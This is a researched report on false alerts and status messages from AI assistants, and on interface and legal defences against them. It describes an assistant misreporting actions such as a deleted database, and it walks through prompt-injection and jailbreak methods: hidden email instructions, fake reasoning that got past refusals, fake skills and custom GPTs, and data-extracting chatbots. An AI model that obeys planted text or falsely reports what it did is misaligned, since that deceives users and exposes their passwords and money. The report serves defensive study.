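| What the application recorded | What the assistant can report |
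|---|---|
| No request to the payment service | "I haven't sent this payment." |
| Request refused because the session had ended | "The payment service refused the request because your session has ended." |
| Request sent, no answer within the time limit | "I don't know whether the payment went through." |
| Payment accepted but pending | "The bank has accepted the payment but hasn't completed it." |
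| Payment completed | "Payment sent." |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. When a service doesn't answer in time, it may or may not have made the payment. "Payment failed" would be as unfounded as "Payment sent", and a customer who believed the payment had failed might pay twice. The assistant should check the payment's status before suggesting another attempt.

A return value can show that the service refused a refund, but to report that the company forbids refunds after 30 days, the assistant needs the current text of the rule. To say whether an action can be undone, it needs the documentation and the current state of the system, since a rollback feature is no use if nobody saved an earlier version. Replit has since given its agent access to the internal documentation, which should prevent the mistake Lemkin encountered, but the agent would still have to look up which saved versions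 exist.

### The record beside the reply

The host application can also let users compare what the assistant says it did with a record of its tool requests. The application gives each request an identifier and stores the request, the time and the return value. It then displays the stored values next to the assistant's reply, without passing them through the model. A customer might see "14:02 Balance lookup: completed. No other account actions." under the reply "I've cancelled the payment".

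The application should state plainly when a request led to no action. If it lists only successful actions, a customer can catch the assistant claiming an action it never took only by noticing that the action is missing from the list. The application should also keep the record of actions outside the text that the model writes, because models have invented whole tool results, and an invented result inside the reply could look like the real record.

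Raw return values are often unreadable, so developers would have to write a fixed plain-language sentence for each one. An agent that makes hundreds of requests an hour poses a harder problem, because nobody will read an entry for each request. The application could show only actions that change something, such as payments and deletions, and keep the rest in a log. Even a short record will not help everyone, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

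SaaStr advises companies to log every action an AI agent takes and to check its claims about recovery against documentation and procedures that do not depend on the AI. An ordinary user may find a control that works without the assistant more useful than more logs or documentation to read. A restore button that calls the backup system directly would have let Lemkin test the agent's claim in one click, and a bank could put a similar cancel button beside each pending payment.

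## How outsiders put false alerts into an assistant's voice

Some false alerts are deliberate, unlike the false reports about the MacBook, the deleted database and Cursor's login rule. The people behind them usually want a password, a payment or control of a computer. They can put an alert in front of an assistant's user in four ways, which differ in how much of what the user sees is genuine.

| Route | How the session notice reaches a bank customer | What is genuine |
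|---|---|---|
| Planted text | The bank's assistant reads an email with hidden instructions and repeats the notice | The assistant and the application around it |
| Third-party component | An outside developer's app gives the notice inside a platform the customer trusts | The platform |
| Deceptive operator | A business builds its own assistant to collect passwords and has it give the notice | The language model |
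| Counterfeit assistant | A copy of the bank's assistant displays the notice | Nothing the customer sees |

Counts of victims are rare, and much of the evidence comes from demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often it does.

### A security alert hidden in an email

When a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, the model reads the email's text along with the request. An attacker can therefore send an email containing an instruction to the model, such as to end the summary with a particular warning. This is called an indirect prompt injection. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's warning appears in the assistant's reply, even though the attacker has not broken into the user's account or the assistant's software.

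*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) described such an attack on Gemini for Workspace, the assistant that Google builds into Gmail and its office programs. An outside researcher had submitted it to 0din, a Mozilla programme, managed by Figueroa, that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI products. The sender used formatting to hide the instruction from the recipient. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a warning about a compromised Gmail password, with a phone number to call and a reference number.

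The email needed no link or attachment, so spam filters had little to detect. The recipient had asked for the summary, and Google could plausibly send a warning about a Gmail password. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing* describes a journalist's test in which Gemini displayed a similar warning with a link instead of the phone number.

The attack on Gemini was a demonstration with no victims, and it did not measure whether recipients would believe the warning. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini for Workspace has been exploited to send emails* reports that Google told the news site BleepingComputer it had no evidence of anyone using the attack for real. This is some evidence that nobody had, because Google runs Gmail and can look for hidden text in messages. But Google could miss cases, because a person who reads a summary and then phones a fraudster leaves little trace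 of Gemini's part in it.

Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) lists the defences Google described in response. The company keeps a growing catalogue of malicious instructions, trains its models not to follow them, removes suspicious links from summaries, and has Gemini ask for confirmation before certain actions. Removing links doesn't remove phone numbers. Figueroa proposed scanning Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and removing invisible text before the model reads the email. Removing invisible text would have stopped this attack, but users could also miss a visible instruction, because people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the whole email.

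Google explains on a help page that Gemini may warn users about security risks in their content, leave the malicious part out of its answer, or not answer at all. Gmail users may therefore see genuine security warnings from Gemini, which makes a planted one less surprising.

### Why models obey text they should only read

These defences target known attacks. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) looks for a common cause and argues that models judge who wrote a text by how it sounds.

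An email or web page reaches the model under the role "tool", so the model should treat it as information and not as orders. To find out whether models keep track of these role labels internally, Ye and colleagues took neutral passages from the web and put each one under five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the label. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to work out the label from that activity. For each token *t*, with internal activity *h*, it gives a score that they call "Userness":

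Userness(t) = P(the label is "user" | h)

Researchers applied the classifier to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. Text written by users still scored between 76 and 88 percent on average after they relabelled it as tool output. If the models had relied on the label, the score would have been close to zero.

The same thing happened with models' private reasoning. In one conversation about gardening, the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 85 percent as reasoning under the correct label, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's.

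Ye and colleagues tested whether this affects behaviour by adding fake reasoning, written in the style of six OpenAI models, to harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before, but complied with about 60 percent when the fake reasoning was included. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. Rephrasing the fake reasoning to keep the argument but lose the style cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

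Another of their experiments is closer to the Gemini attack. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. Only the text around the command varied, and some versions attributed the command to the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent followed the command 2 percent of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70 percent when it was highest. Versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by Userness.

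Figueroa gives a similar explanation for the Gemini attack, believing that Gemini gave the hidden instruction priority because it was written as if it came from an administrator. Ye and colleagues' results make this explanation more plausible, but they did not test Gemini, so the results do not confirm it.

It is harder to show that mistaking the source causes the obedience. *Role confusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it does. The classifier scores the input before the model writes anything, so obedience cannot have raised the score. Any hidden third factor would have to respond to both real labels and false claims about the source. One possible factor is how strongly the model registers a passage as an order. A real user label and a false claim to be the user could both strengthen that impression, even if the model does not separately represent who is speaking. Attackers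 benefit either way, but developers need to know the cause to fix the problem through training.

In an online account last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models could by then mostly resist fake reasoning. They think these models had learned to distrust reasoning that didn't sound like their own but still did not track the labels properly. They also cite a test from May 2026 in which automated injection attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 percent against GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced both. The classifier results come from open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may track labels better.

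### The model's mistake and the reader's

Ye and colleagues compare the models' error to guessing a stranger's profession from their clothes and speech instead of checking their ID. People made much the same error when they trusted a fake message in Alexa's voice or typed a password into a copied window.

The model's input contains a source label that the attacker normally cannot change, while someone reading a chat reply has no such label for each sentence. But the model gives the label too little weight, like the people in 2006 who judged websites by their logos even though they could see the address bar. Wording that fools one person's assistant will also probably fool many others that run the same model, whereas people differ enough that a trick that fools one may not fool the next.

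A planted alert needs both errors. The model has to take the email's hidden text for a legitimate instruction, and the reader has to take the resulting sentence for a warning from Google. The expected number of people who act on the alert is

N × s × m × a

where N is the number of emails, s is the share of recipients who ask for a summary, m is the share of those summaries that include the alert, and a is the share of readers who act on it. Suppose an attacker sends a million emails, 5 percent of recipients ask for a summary, the model repeats the alert in 10 percent of those, and 5 percent of the readers act. That makes 50,000 summaries, 5,000 alerts and 250 victims. If a better model lowers m to 1 percent, there are 25.

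These numbers are invented, and the Gemini demonstration measured none of them. They show why a model that resists most injections may still be unsafe when sending another email costs almost nothing. Attackers can also test different wordings on their own accounts and send only the one that works best, so the relevant m may be much higher than a model's average failure rate in a test.

### Apps that speak with the platform's voice

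An outside developer whose app runs inside an assistant doesn't need to trick a model into repeating anything, because the app may already speak in the assistant's voice, as Alexa's skills did. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) examines voice masquerading on Alexa and Google's assistant, where a malicious app can pretend to be another app or the assistant itself.

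The attack exploits people's uncertainty about which program is listening. Alexa handled "exit" itself, but it passed "stop" and "cancel" to the running skill, which was supposed to end itself. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Among the Alexa users, 91 percent said "stop" to end a skill and 14 percent said "exit". A malicious skill could therefore answer "stop" with "Goodbye" and keep listening. About half of all the owners had tried to change the volume by voice during a skill, and about a quarter had tried to open another skill. The speakers did not support either, so a malicious skill could pretend to do what the user had asked.

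Google's assistant gave users more cues, with a distinctive accent and special sounds when an app started or stopped. But when the researchers' own app played recordings of these signals, participants could not tell them from the real ones.

Amazon also let skills send written cards to the app on a user's phone. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a card to tell users that an account had expired and give them a link to renew it. This would closely resemble the false session notice, but they did not test it on anyone.

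Researchers published harmless skills on Amazon's market under names similar to that of a popular sleep-sounds skill. Of 9,582 requests from real users, 52 were attempts to switch to another skill and 485 were attempts to stop, so about 5.6 percent gave the skill a chance to impersonate something. The skills were not used for impersonation, so the experiment measured only how often the opportunity arose, and no users were attacked.

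As a defence, Zhang and colleagues built a detector that compares a skill's replies with known system messages. Legitimate replies scored at most 0.79 for similarity in meaning, and paraphrased system messages scored at least 0.83, so they set the threshold at 0.8. Together with a second check on what users were asking for, the detector caught all 25 attacks they had written. The margin is narrow, though, and the legitimate replies came only from their own sleep-sound skills and 20 popular ones. A bank's skill would probably set off more false alarms, because its legitimate replies may mention sessions and accounts.

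*Smart Spies* (2019) describes how the German security firm Security Research Labs built demonstration apps for Alexa and Google Home that asked users for their passwords. After the platforms had reviewed and approved an app, the researchers changed its greeting to a false error saying that it was not available in the user's country. The app then stayed silent for a while so that the user would assume it had closed. Finally, it announced an important security update for the device and asked the user to say their password to start the update.

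The false error makes the false update more believable, because a user who thinks the app never started has no reason to attribute a later voice to it rather than to the device. Changing the app after approval did not trigger a second review. SRLabs told both companies about the attacks, but in December 2019, six weeks after disclosing them publicly, it found that they were still possible.

SRLabs did not measure how many people would say their password aloud, and it reports no victims. Major and colleagues found that most people they surveyed did not believe they could change their Amazon password by voice, so some listeners might have found the request odd.

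### A false outage notice on the real ChatGPT site

In September 2026, criminals used this route against ChatGPT users. ChatGPT lets people create custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that follow their creator's instructions and run on OpenAI's website. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers created one named "Plus 5.6" and promoted it through sponsored Google results for "chatgpt". The security company Huntress discovered the campaign.

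"Plus 5.6" gave essentially the same answer whatever people typed, according to *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026). *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) gives the answer's heading as "Service Availability Notice". The answer claimed that the model had limited availability on the main site and offered a link to a "backup domain". The link led to a page that imitated a security check by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and told visitors to prove they were human by pasting a command into their computer. The command installed a program that let the attackers view the screen, search files and use the camera and microphone.

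The victims were on the real ChatGPT site, so checking the address bar would have revealed nothing wrong. A name like "Plus 5.6" sounds like an OpenAI model, and an outage notice makes sense to someone whose question has just gone unanswered. The notice gave people a reason to leave the real site for a fake page, where they might have been more suspicious if they had arrived without an explanation. The notice itself did no damage and didn't include a password prompt.

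In this real attack, Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents involving the fake security page, but confirmed a custom GPT as the starting point in only two. Palmer's report of at least 40 infections is accurate for the whole campaign, but the chatbot did not necessarily deceive all of those victims. Two is a minimum, because Huntress sees only the computers it monitors and could not trace every victim's path. No one knows how many people read the notice and ignored it, so the case gives no success rate to compare with those from the password-window experiments.

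OpenAI had removed "Plus 5.6" by 25 September, but researchers found another custom GPT from the same campaign two days later. Zorz checked that one on 29 September and found it still online, though it no longer led to the malicious page.

Attackers have also used pages that people can publish on assistants' websites, without having a chatbot answer the victim:

- In June 2026, criminals displayed a false outage notice on a shared ChatGPT page. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026) describes a notice that blamed heavy traffic and urged people to download a desktop app. Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026) explains that the download was malware, and that the attackers had used ChatGPT's ability to display code as a finished web page.
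- Securonix's *FakeAgent* covers a similar attack through a user-made page on Anthropic's claude.ai, which reached 29 organisations. The page had 7,100 views before Anthropic removed it, but many of those visitors may not have downloaded anything.
- Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes attackers who steered ChatGPT and Grok into giving harmful advice about freeing disk space, then shared the conversations publicly and pushed them up Google's results.

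In the disk-space case, the assistant's words were advice, and readers could have taken them as such. The outage pages looked like official notices from the service itself. Someone who has just clicked a ChatGPT link would probably find a finished page at ChatGPT's own address more convincing than a sentence in a chat bubble, so the outage cases are weaker evidence of what plain text can do.

### Chatbots built to collect personal information

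"Plus 5.6" pretended to be part of ChatGPT. An operator can also run a deceptive assistant under its own name, and people may talk to it for a long time because it is useful. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much such an assistant could learn about its users.

King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes a randomised controlled trial with 502 participants. Some talked to ordinary chatbots, and others to chatbots whose system prompts instructed them to collect personal information. Some of the latter were direct, some appealed to benefits for the user, and others relied on reciprocity, the give and take of ordinary conversation. The researchers built the chatbots from off-the-shelf models, Mistral and two versions of Llama, and told participants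 the purpose of the study only afterwards.

The malicious chatbots in the study obtained significantly more personal information than the ordinary ones, up to 12.5 times as much. How much harm that increase would cause depends on the baseline, because going from 0.2 items per person to 2.5 and going from 2 items to 25 are both 12.5-fold increases.

Zhan and colleagues found that the social strategies worked best and also kept users' sense of risk low. A terse request that sounds like a system message may therefore be a poor way to get people to talk about their lives. Passwords could be different, because people expect a login page to ask for one but would find it strange if a friendly chatbot did. Sundar and Kim found that people who believed in machines were more willing to give card details to a machine agent. This doesn't conflict with Zhan and colleagues' result, because their chatbots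 were all machines and differed only in manner.

The people who gave up information were participants in a university experiment, and none of the three strategies imitated a system message. But the trial does show that an operator can make an ordinary model work against its users with written instructions alone. Zhan and colleagues add in their conference slides that OpenAI's store for custom GPTs had more than three million chatbots, although that figure doesn't show how many were malicious.

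A platform can remove a malicious chatbot it hosts, as OpenAI did with "Plus 5.6", but an operator who runs an open model on its own computers does not depend on such a platform.

### Copies of the assistant itself

Some browsers now have an assistant in a panel beside the web page. A malicious browser extension can draw an imitation of that panel, so that the user types questions into the attacker's software. The fake panel can pass most questions to a real model and give normal answers, but add a false alert when the user mentions a bank or a password. In an October 2025 demonstration that had no victims, the security company SquareX showed such a panel in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

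Making models better at resisting planted instructions doesn't help against a counterfeit panel, because the attacker controls everything in it. The user's best chance is to avoid installing the extension.

Criminals have used cruder counterfeits in real attacks. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* (2026) reviews the security company's casework for the year to June 2026. Sophos confirmed hostile use of AI in 34 of the 86 cases its staff had tagged as involving it, and added four more cases from its analysts' investigations. One of those four was a fake Claude website that installed a previously unknown backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a computer. The site counts as one case regardless of how many people it deceived.

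Sophos finds it somewhat reassuring that these attacks end in malware, which existing security software is designed to detect. But a fake assistant that only asks for a password installs nothing further for that software to find.

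## Displays that show who is speaking

A system can prove that a message is its own by doing something an imitator cannot. Operating systems and browsers use things that ordinary programs do not control, such as certain keys and parts of the screen, because wording and appearance are easy to copy. These protections also depend on the user to notice or do something, and when they fail, it is usually because the user did not.

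### A key that only the system receives

When someone presses Control-Alt-Delete in Windows, the keys go first to the kernel, the part of the operating system that deals directly with the hardware, and Windows then displays its own screen. Unless an attacker has already compromised the kernel, a fake login window never receives the keys and cannot stop the real screen from appearing.

The user has to press the keys before typing a password, even when the screen does not ask for them. *Abusing Modern Browser Features for Phishing*, from the security firm Certitude, notes that organisations can make Windows require the keys at every login, in the hope that users will then suspect a login screen that skips this step. The bank customers who overlooked a missing picture give reason to doubt that they will. But a user who presses the keys out of habit will expose a fake screen without having to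 suspect it.

Schneier on Security's *Impersonating iOS Password Prompts* (2017) describes a similar problem on iPhones, which asked for the user's Apple password in pop-up windows that could appear inside any app and that any app could copy exactly. One reader suggested that genuine prompts should require a press of the home button, which apps could not intercept. Another noted that pressing the button already exposed a fake, because the fake window closed along with the app that had drawn it. A third warned that an app could pretend the secure mode was still active after it had ended, and that no mechanism would work if prompts became too frequent. The readers offered arguments rather than test results, but the point about frequent prompts fits the research on habituation.

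A secure attention key proves only that a display comes from the operating system, so a bank customer cannot use it to check whether the bank's server has ended their session.

### The part of the window that pages cannot reach

A browser gives each web page a rectangle to draw in and reserves the strip above it. The address bar is in that strip, so a page cannot change the address shown there. Some of the browser's prompts overlap the strip, and a page cannot reproduce that overlap because it cannot draw outside its rectangle.

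The strip helps only users who look at it and know which address to expect. Many people in the earlier experiments did not look, or trusted an imitation of the strip inside the page. Phone browsers often hide the strip as the user scrolls. The address identifies the site, not the author of each sentence on it, so it could not expose the false notice from "Plus 5.6".

A page in full-screen mode can draw over the whole screen, including the area where the strip was, and could imitate an entire desktop. Browsers therefore allow full screen only after the user clicks or presses something on the page. They also show a notice explaining how to leave full screen, which stays up for several seconds. The page should not be able to hide this notice, but it can wait until the notice disappears before showing a fake login screen, so the user has to see the notice and remember it later.

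Certitude built a demonstration in which a website filled the screen with a fake Windows login. The browser's full-screen notice often did not appear, but sometimes it appeared briefly, so the attack was not fully reliable. The researchers tested it on devices, not on unsuspecting people. They reported the problem to the developers of Chrome and Firefox in May 2024 and published their findings almost two years later, still without a date for a fix. As far as they know, a website cannot intercept Control-Alt-Delete, so a user who pressed those keys would have discovered the fake.

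### Secrets shared with the system

The picture customers chose in Schechter and colleagues' bank study was a secret they shared with the bank. A reader of the iPhone post proposed the same for devices. The system would take a photo when the user sets up an account, keep it where apps cannot read it, and show it in every genuine prompt.

This works only if users refuse to continue when the picture is missing or wrong. Suppose a share n of them would refuse, and an imitator picks at random from k possible pictures. The share of users that the picture protects is

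n × (1 − 1/k)

In the bank study, 2 of 25 people, or 8 percent, noticed that their secret picture was missing. At that rate, a secret chosen from 10 possible pictures would protect 7.2 percent of users, and one chosen from 1,000 would protect just under 8 percent. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but making the secret harder to guess clearly achieves little when so few people notice that it is missing.

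An imitator may not have to guess the picture, either, because a fake site can pass the customer's username to the real bank and copy the picture that comes back. Personal details that many services already have are even weaker proof of who is speaking. Certitude's fake login screen could show the visitor's own name and profile picture, even though the website could not read either.

An assistant's host application could display a phrase chosen by the customer beside every genuine notice, but it would have to keep the phrase out of the model's input. If the customer typed the phrase into the chat, or the assistant saved it to memory, a planted instruction could make the model repeat it above a false notice.

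### Keeping system messages out of the conversation

The host application is to the assistant roughly what the browser is to a web page, so it can reserve part of the screen for messages from programs that have detected something. In the bank's chat, the division could look like this:

| On the screen | Who supplies the words | Where they appear | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session notice | The bank's application | A dialog outside the conversation | The fact that the session has ended |
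| Sign-in | The bank's sign-in page | A separate page | The fact that sign-in succeeded |
| Approval of a payment | The application, from the payment request | A dialog outside the conversation | "Approved" or "refused" |
| Help and explanation | The model | The conversation | The customer's messages |

The model can still write "Your session has expired. Sign in again to continue", and the customer may believe it. But the conversation contains no password box. A customer who uses the application's own sign-in button will either reach the genuine page or find that they are still signed in. The false notice wastes a minute of their time but doesn't expose their password, even if they believe it.

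Customers can still lose this protection by typing the password into the chat as an ordinary message or following a link in the reply. The application can restrict links to the bank's addresses. It can also warn customers not to put passwords in the chat, although research on warnings gives little reason to rely on one.

The host application also decides how the model's text may look. It can allow bold type and lists but block coloured boxes, buttons and the icons it uses for its own warnings. The model could still imitate a warning with capital letters and a triangle emoji. If the assistant can produce images, it could also draw a picture of the whole dialog box, much as a fake website can with an address bar. The application can filter out the emoji and frame every image, but neither measure stops a plain sentence from sounding authoritative.

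Suppose a bank marks its genuine notices with the words "Verified bank message" at the top of a chat bubble. The model can write those words too, so a customer who has learned to trust the label would be easier to fool than one who has never seen it. The label is useful only if the application displays it where the model cannot write, and if customers know that the same words inside a reply are not proof that a message is from the bank.

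The model cannot remove a label that identifies every reply as AI-written, but the label would be the same on a true report and a false one. A customer who assumes that a bank's assistant can see their session would read the label and still believe a false report.

Approval dialogs need similar care even when they are outside the conversation. Security researchers have found that an assistant's text can mislead people even inside a genuine approval dialog. The bank's application should therefore take the payee and amount from the request it is about to send, and leave the model's description of the payment in the chat. Li and colleagues' results with alerts showed that even a dialog that interrupts people will not catch every problem.

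### A check that does not depend on the user

Password managers can do some of the checking for the user. In a browser, they fill in a password only if the site's domain matches the one stored with that password, however convincing the site's logo is.

This protects a customer who follows an assistant's link to a fake bank, unless they copy the password across by hand. It doesn't protect against a password box that the bank's own assistant creates on the bank's website, because the domain is correct there. The host application therefore has to prevent the model from creating such a box.

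The check is often weaker outside browsers. In *Vault Raider*, Infantino, Ali and colleagues examined how five password managers fill passwords into desktop apps. On a Mac, 1Password verified an app's digital signature and which web domains the app was associated with. The Windows version made no comparable checks because Windows lacked the necessary mechanisms. The researchers built malicious apps that extracted passwords from managers on both systems, although on a Mac the user first had to grant the app a special permission. They used test accounts, so the experiments show that such attacks are possible but do not measure how many people would install such an app. A bank with a desktop app could make the stronger check available by opening its sign-in page in the customer's usual browser.

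### Separate voices and sounds

A smart speaker without a screen can't reserve part of a display for system messages. Its maker could instead use one voice for the system and another for outside developers' apps, or play a particular sound before every system message. For the two voices to work, listeners would have to remember which is which, and apps would have to be prevented from producing the system's voice.

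That second condition is hard to meet if apps can play recordings, as Zhang and colleagues showed with Google's signals. A platform could generate all third-party speech itself and ban recordings, but this would also rule out honest uses, such as the quiz show host's voice in the Jeopardy skill.

Major and colleagues' Jeopardy result is weak evidence that a different voice helps, but the programme's famous name may have mattered as much. A much better test would compare the same false system message in two voices, which they did not do in their survey.

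Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *SkillFence*, doubt that a spoken equivalent of the browser's padlock would be practical, and argue that users have to be protected before an app starts. They asked Amazon to approve a skill called "PhitBit", which sounds like the fitness service Fitbit. Amazon's reviewers did not let them copy Fitbit's graphics, but accepted Fitbit's own privacy policy and account-linking addresses. Amazon eventually approved the skill, but the researchers never published it. If Alexa had read a skill's details aloud, it could have read out details copied from the real company.

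Their alternative is a browser extension that checks which websites and phone apps a person already uses. Someone who often visits Fitbit's website probably means Fitbit when they say the name, so the extension enables that skill and disables others that sound like it. With data from 116 people, it selected the intended skill in about 91 percent of cases, with a false acceptance rate of about 20 percent. In live trials of the selected skills, the number of times Alexa opened a wrong one fell from 17 to 0. The extension makes it less likely that an impostor speaks, but it doesn't prevent false notices from a skill the person meant to open.

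### Asking for input through an outside server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting assistants to outside services. A bank could run an MCP server that looks up balances, and the host application would contact it for the customer. Sometimes the server needs information from the user before it can continue. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out two ways to request it.

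In form mode, the server describes a short form and the host application displays it. The answers pass through the host application, so servers must not use forms to request passwords, payment credentials or other secrets that give access or authorise a transaction. For those, the server must use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page. Before opening the page, the host application must show the full address and get the user's consent. It must also open the page where neither the application nor the model can read what the user types. On an iPhone, for example, developers can use Apple's separate Safari view, but not an embedded page that the app can inspect.

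If everyone follows the rules, a password entered this way never reaches the conversation. But the ban on requesting secrets in forms works only if the server complies. A text field can have any title, so a server that ignores the ban could request a password under another name. The host application could search for suspicious titles, but the protocol does not require it to.

The protocol requires the host application to make clear which server is asking and to let the user decline. It does not specify how this display should look, so one application might use a separate dialog and another might put the server's name in small grey type inside the chat. It recommends but does not require highlighting the site's domain and warning about suspicious addresses.

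These rules also apply only to requests from servers, so they don't cover an assistant that writes "Please type your password here" in an ordinary reply.

Under the protocol, the host application records "accept" when the user agrees to open the page. This means that the user consented to open it, but does not directly show whether they went on to sign in. If the user closed the page without signing in, an assistant that wrote "You're signed in" at this point would be making a false status report.

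A real page at its correct address can still be part of a fraud. A server might create a sign-in link for one user, who sends it to someone else. If the second person signs in, the server could connect their account to the first user's session. The second person would see nothing wrong with the address, so the protocol requires the server to confirm that the same person started and finished the sign-in.

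Some host applications may support only forms. Agent Client Protocol, a similar standard that connects coding agents to editors, explicitly forbids the agent from asking for the secret in a form if the application cannot open a page in the required way. The agent must find another safe method or let the operation fail.

### Apps inside the conversation

MCP servers can also supply MCP Apps, small interactive programs that appear inside the conversation. A bank could use one to display a spending chart or a list of pending payments. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), a draft specification for these apps, requires the host application to run each one in a sandbox, an isolated frame with restricted access to everything around it. According to the Model Context Protocol's overview, the sandbox prevents an app from changing the surrounding page or reading the host application's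 cookies.

An app therefore cannot draw over the real controls, but it can draw copies of them inside its own frame. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that an app can display misleading content and advise host applications to show the frame's boundaries clearly.

Other parts of the design make that boundary less visible. The draft lets an app request a frame with no border, and lets the host application pass on its own fonts and colours, including those it uses for warnings and dangers. Anthropic's *Design guidelines* for apps in Claude tell developers that an app should feel native, and list status updates and confirmations among the good uses for a small app in the conversation. Claude on the web displays apps without a border unless the developer asks for one. As a result, an honest bank's "Payment sent" card looks tidier, but a dishonest app could also show the false session notice in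 Claude's typeface and warning colour, with no visible edge.

MCP Apps' *Design Guidelines* tell developers not to draw system notifications, permission dialogs or anything that resembles the chat's text box. According to the guidelines, host applications typically put a title bar around the app, showing its name and the service that supplied it. Anthropic displays an app's own icon only if neither the tool's title nor the name of any custom connector contains "Claude" or "Anthropic". When an app fills the screen, Claude keeps its own header and text box visible, which should be harder to overlook than a browser notice that disappears after a few seconds.

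A dishonest developer will ignore the guidelines unless someone enforces them. The host application can inspect an app's template before it runs, but the data that fills the template arrives later. SRLabs exploited a similar gap when it changed the greeting in its Alexa app after the platform had approved the app.

The frame also confines only what an app draws. Under the draft, an app can send a chat message marked as coming from the user, and the host application does not have to ask for the user's consent. The app can also add text to the model's input, and the host application does not have to display that text. An app that is not allowed to draw a session notice could try to get the model to write one instead, and the notice would then appear outside the frame as the assistant's own reply.

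### Interfaces built from approved parts

A2UI, a format Google released in December 2025, limits which interface components an agent can use. According to Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025), the agent sends a description of an interface, and the host application builds it from a catalogue of approved components such as cards, buttons and text fields. Because the description is data rather than code, the agent cannot run its own code in the application. The agent also cannot request a warning banner unless the catalogue includes one.

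Google Cloud claims that this also stops a remote agent from stealing credentials through a component, but an agent can still ask for a password with a text field labelled "Password" and a button. To prevent this, the host application would have to check the labels as well as the components, and even then an agent could choose a label that the check missed.

A2UI's main attraction is that the host application draws everything with its own components, so the agent's output "always feels native to your app", in Google's words. The planned version 1.0 goes further by removing built-in brand colours and leaving the styling to the application's theme. This native look makes false messages more convincing, because a false notice would have none of the flaws that made some people suspicious of the copied password windows. The host application can mark the frame around an MCP app, but an A2UI application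 has to add such a boundary itself.

An agent's messages can include a name and an icon, but these help only if the software that coordinates the agents sets or checks them. Otherwise, a malicious agent could call itself the bank. A2UI is still in early public preview, and it leaves decisions about isolating untrusted components to developers.

The MCP and A2UI documents report no tests of whether people notice a server's name, a border or an address. A useful experiment could show people the same session notice as a plain reply, in an app with a border, in an app without one, and in a dialog outside the conversation. It would also need to include genuine notices and record both where people typed their passwords and what they believed.

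### Handing over the browser

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent in July 2025 with a browser that ran on OpenAI's computers. Users could take control of the browser to sign in to websites. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would not collect or store what they typed while in control, and that the model would not see it.

The handover keeps the password out of the model's input, as MCP's URL mode does, but the browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so the user has to trust OpenAI with the password. The handover also doesn't establish that the page is genuine, because the agent chose the page and a planted instruction could have led it to a fake bank. The user still has to check the address before typing, and their own password manager may not be able to help because the browser is remote.

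Even with a private login, the agent can act inside the account once the user has signed in. The user therefore still needs to approve each payment separately before it is made, with the payee and amount taken from the bank's own page.

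## Existing rules against false system messages

A company that wants to deceive its customers will not build a display that exposes the deception, so its customers have to rely on the law, the rules of app stores and advertising networks, and how the developer of the model has trained it to behave. The closest precedent is the fake virus alert, which US regulators have acted against since at least 2008.

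### Fake virus alerts

A typical alert came from a web page that ran a script simulating an antivirus scan. The page then reported infections and offered a program to remove them. Once installed, the program displayed a request for payment to keep it "up to date".

The 5 percent installation rate that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite for such programs comes from Cova and colleagues, who found the criminals' servers. Records from the same servers show that 7.7 percent of users who received a simulated scan began downloading the fake antivirus program, so about a third of the downloads never led to a reported installation. These users did not know they were being counted, so the figures are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers. But a simulated scan is more elaborate than a sentence in a chat, and the count leaves out anyone who believed the scan and took the computer to a repair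 shop instead.

In December 2008, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued the sellers of several programs marketed through fake computer scans. The main company, Innovative Marketing, had placed ads on popular websites by claiming to represent legitimate businesses. Hidden code in the ads sent some visitors to pages that showed the fake scans. More than a million people bought products with names like WinFixer and XP Antivirus, for $39.95 or more. The court's first order barred the defendants from falsely claiming to have run any computer analysis or to have detected a security problem. An operator under such an order could not have its AI assistant write "Security check complete. No threats found" without running a check.

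Office Depot, a chain of office supply stores, used its own name when its staff offered customers a free computer check-up with a program called PC Health Check. The program first displayed four checkboxes, for slowness, frequent crashes, virus warnings, and problems such as frequent pop-ups. If the customer ticked any of them, the program reported malware symptoms after its scan, whatever the scan had found. The FTC says that an employee warned managers in 2012 that the program would report symptoms even on a computer with nothing wrong. Office Depot kept using it until late 2016, when a Seattle television station reported that stores were claiming to find malware on brand-new computers.

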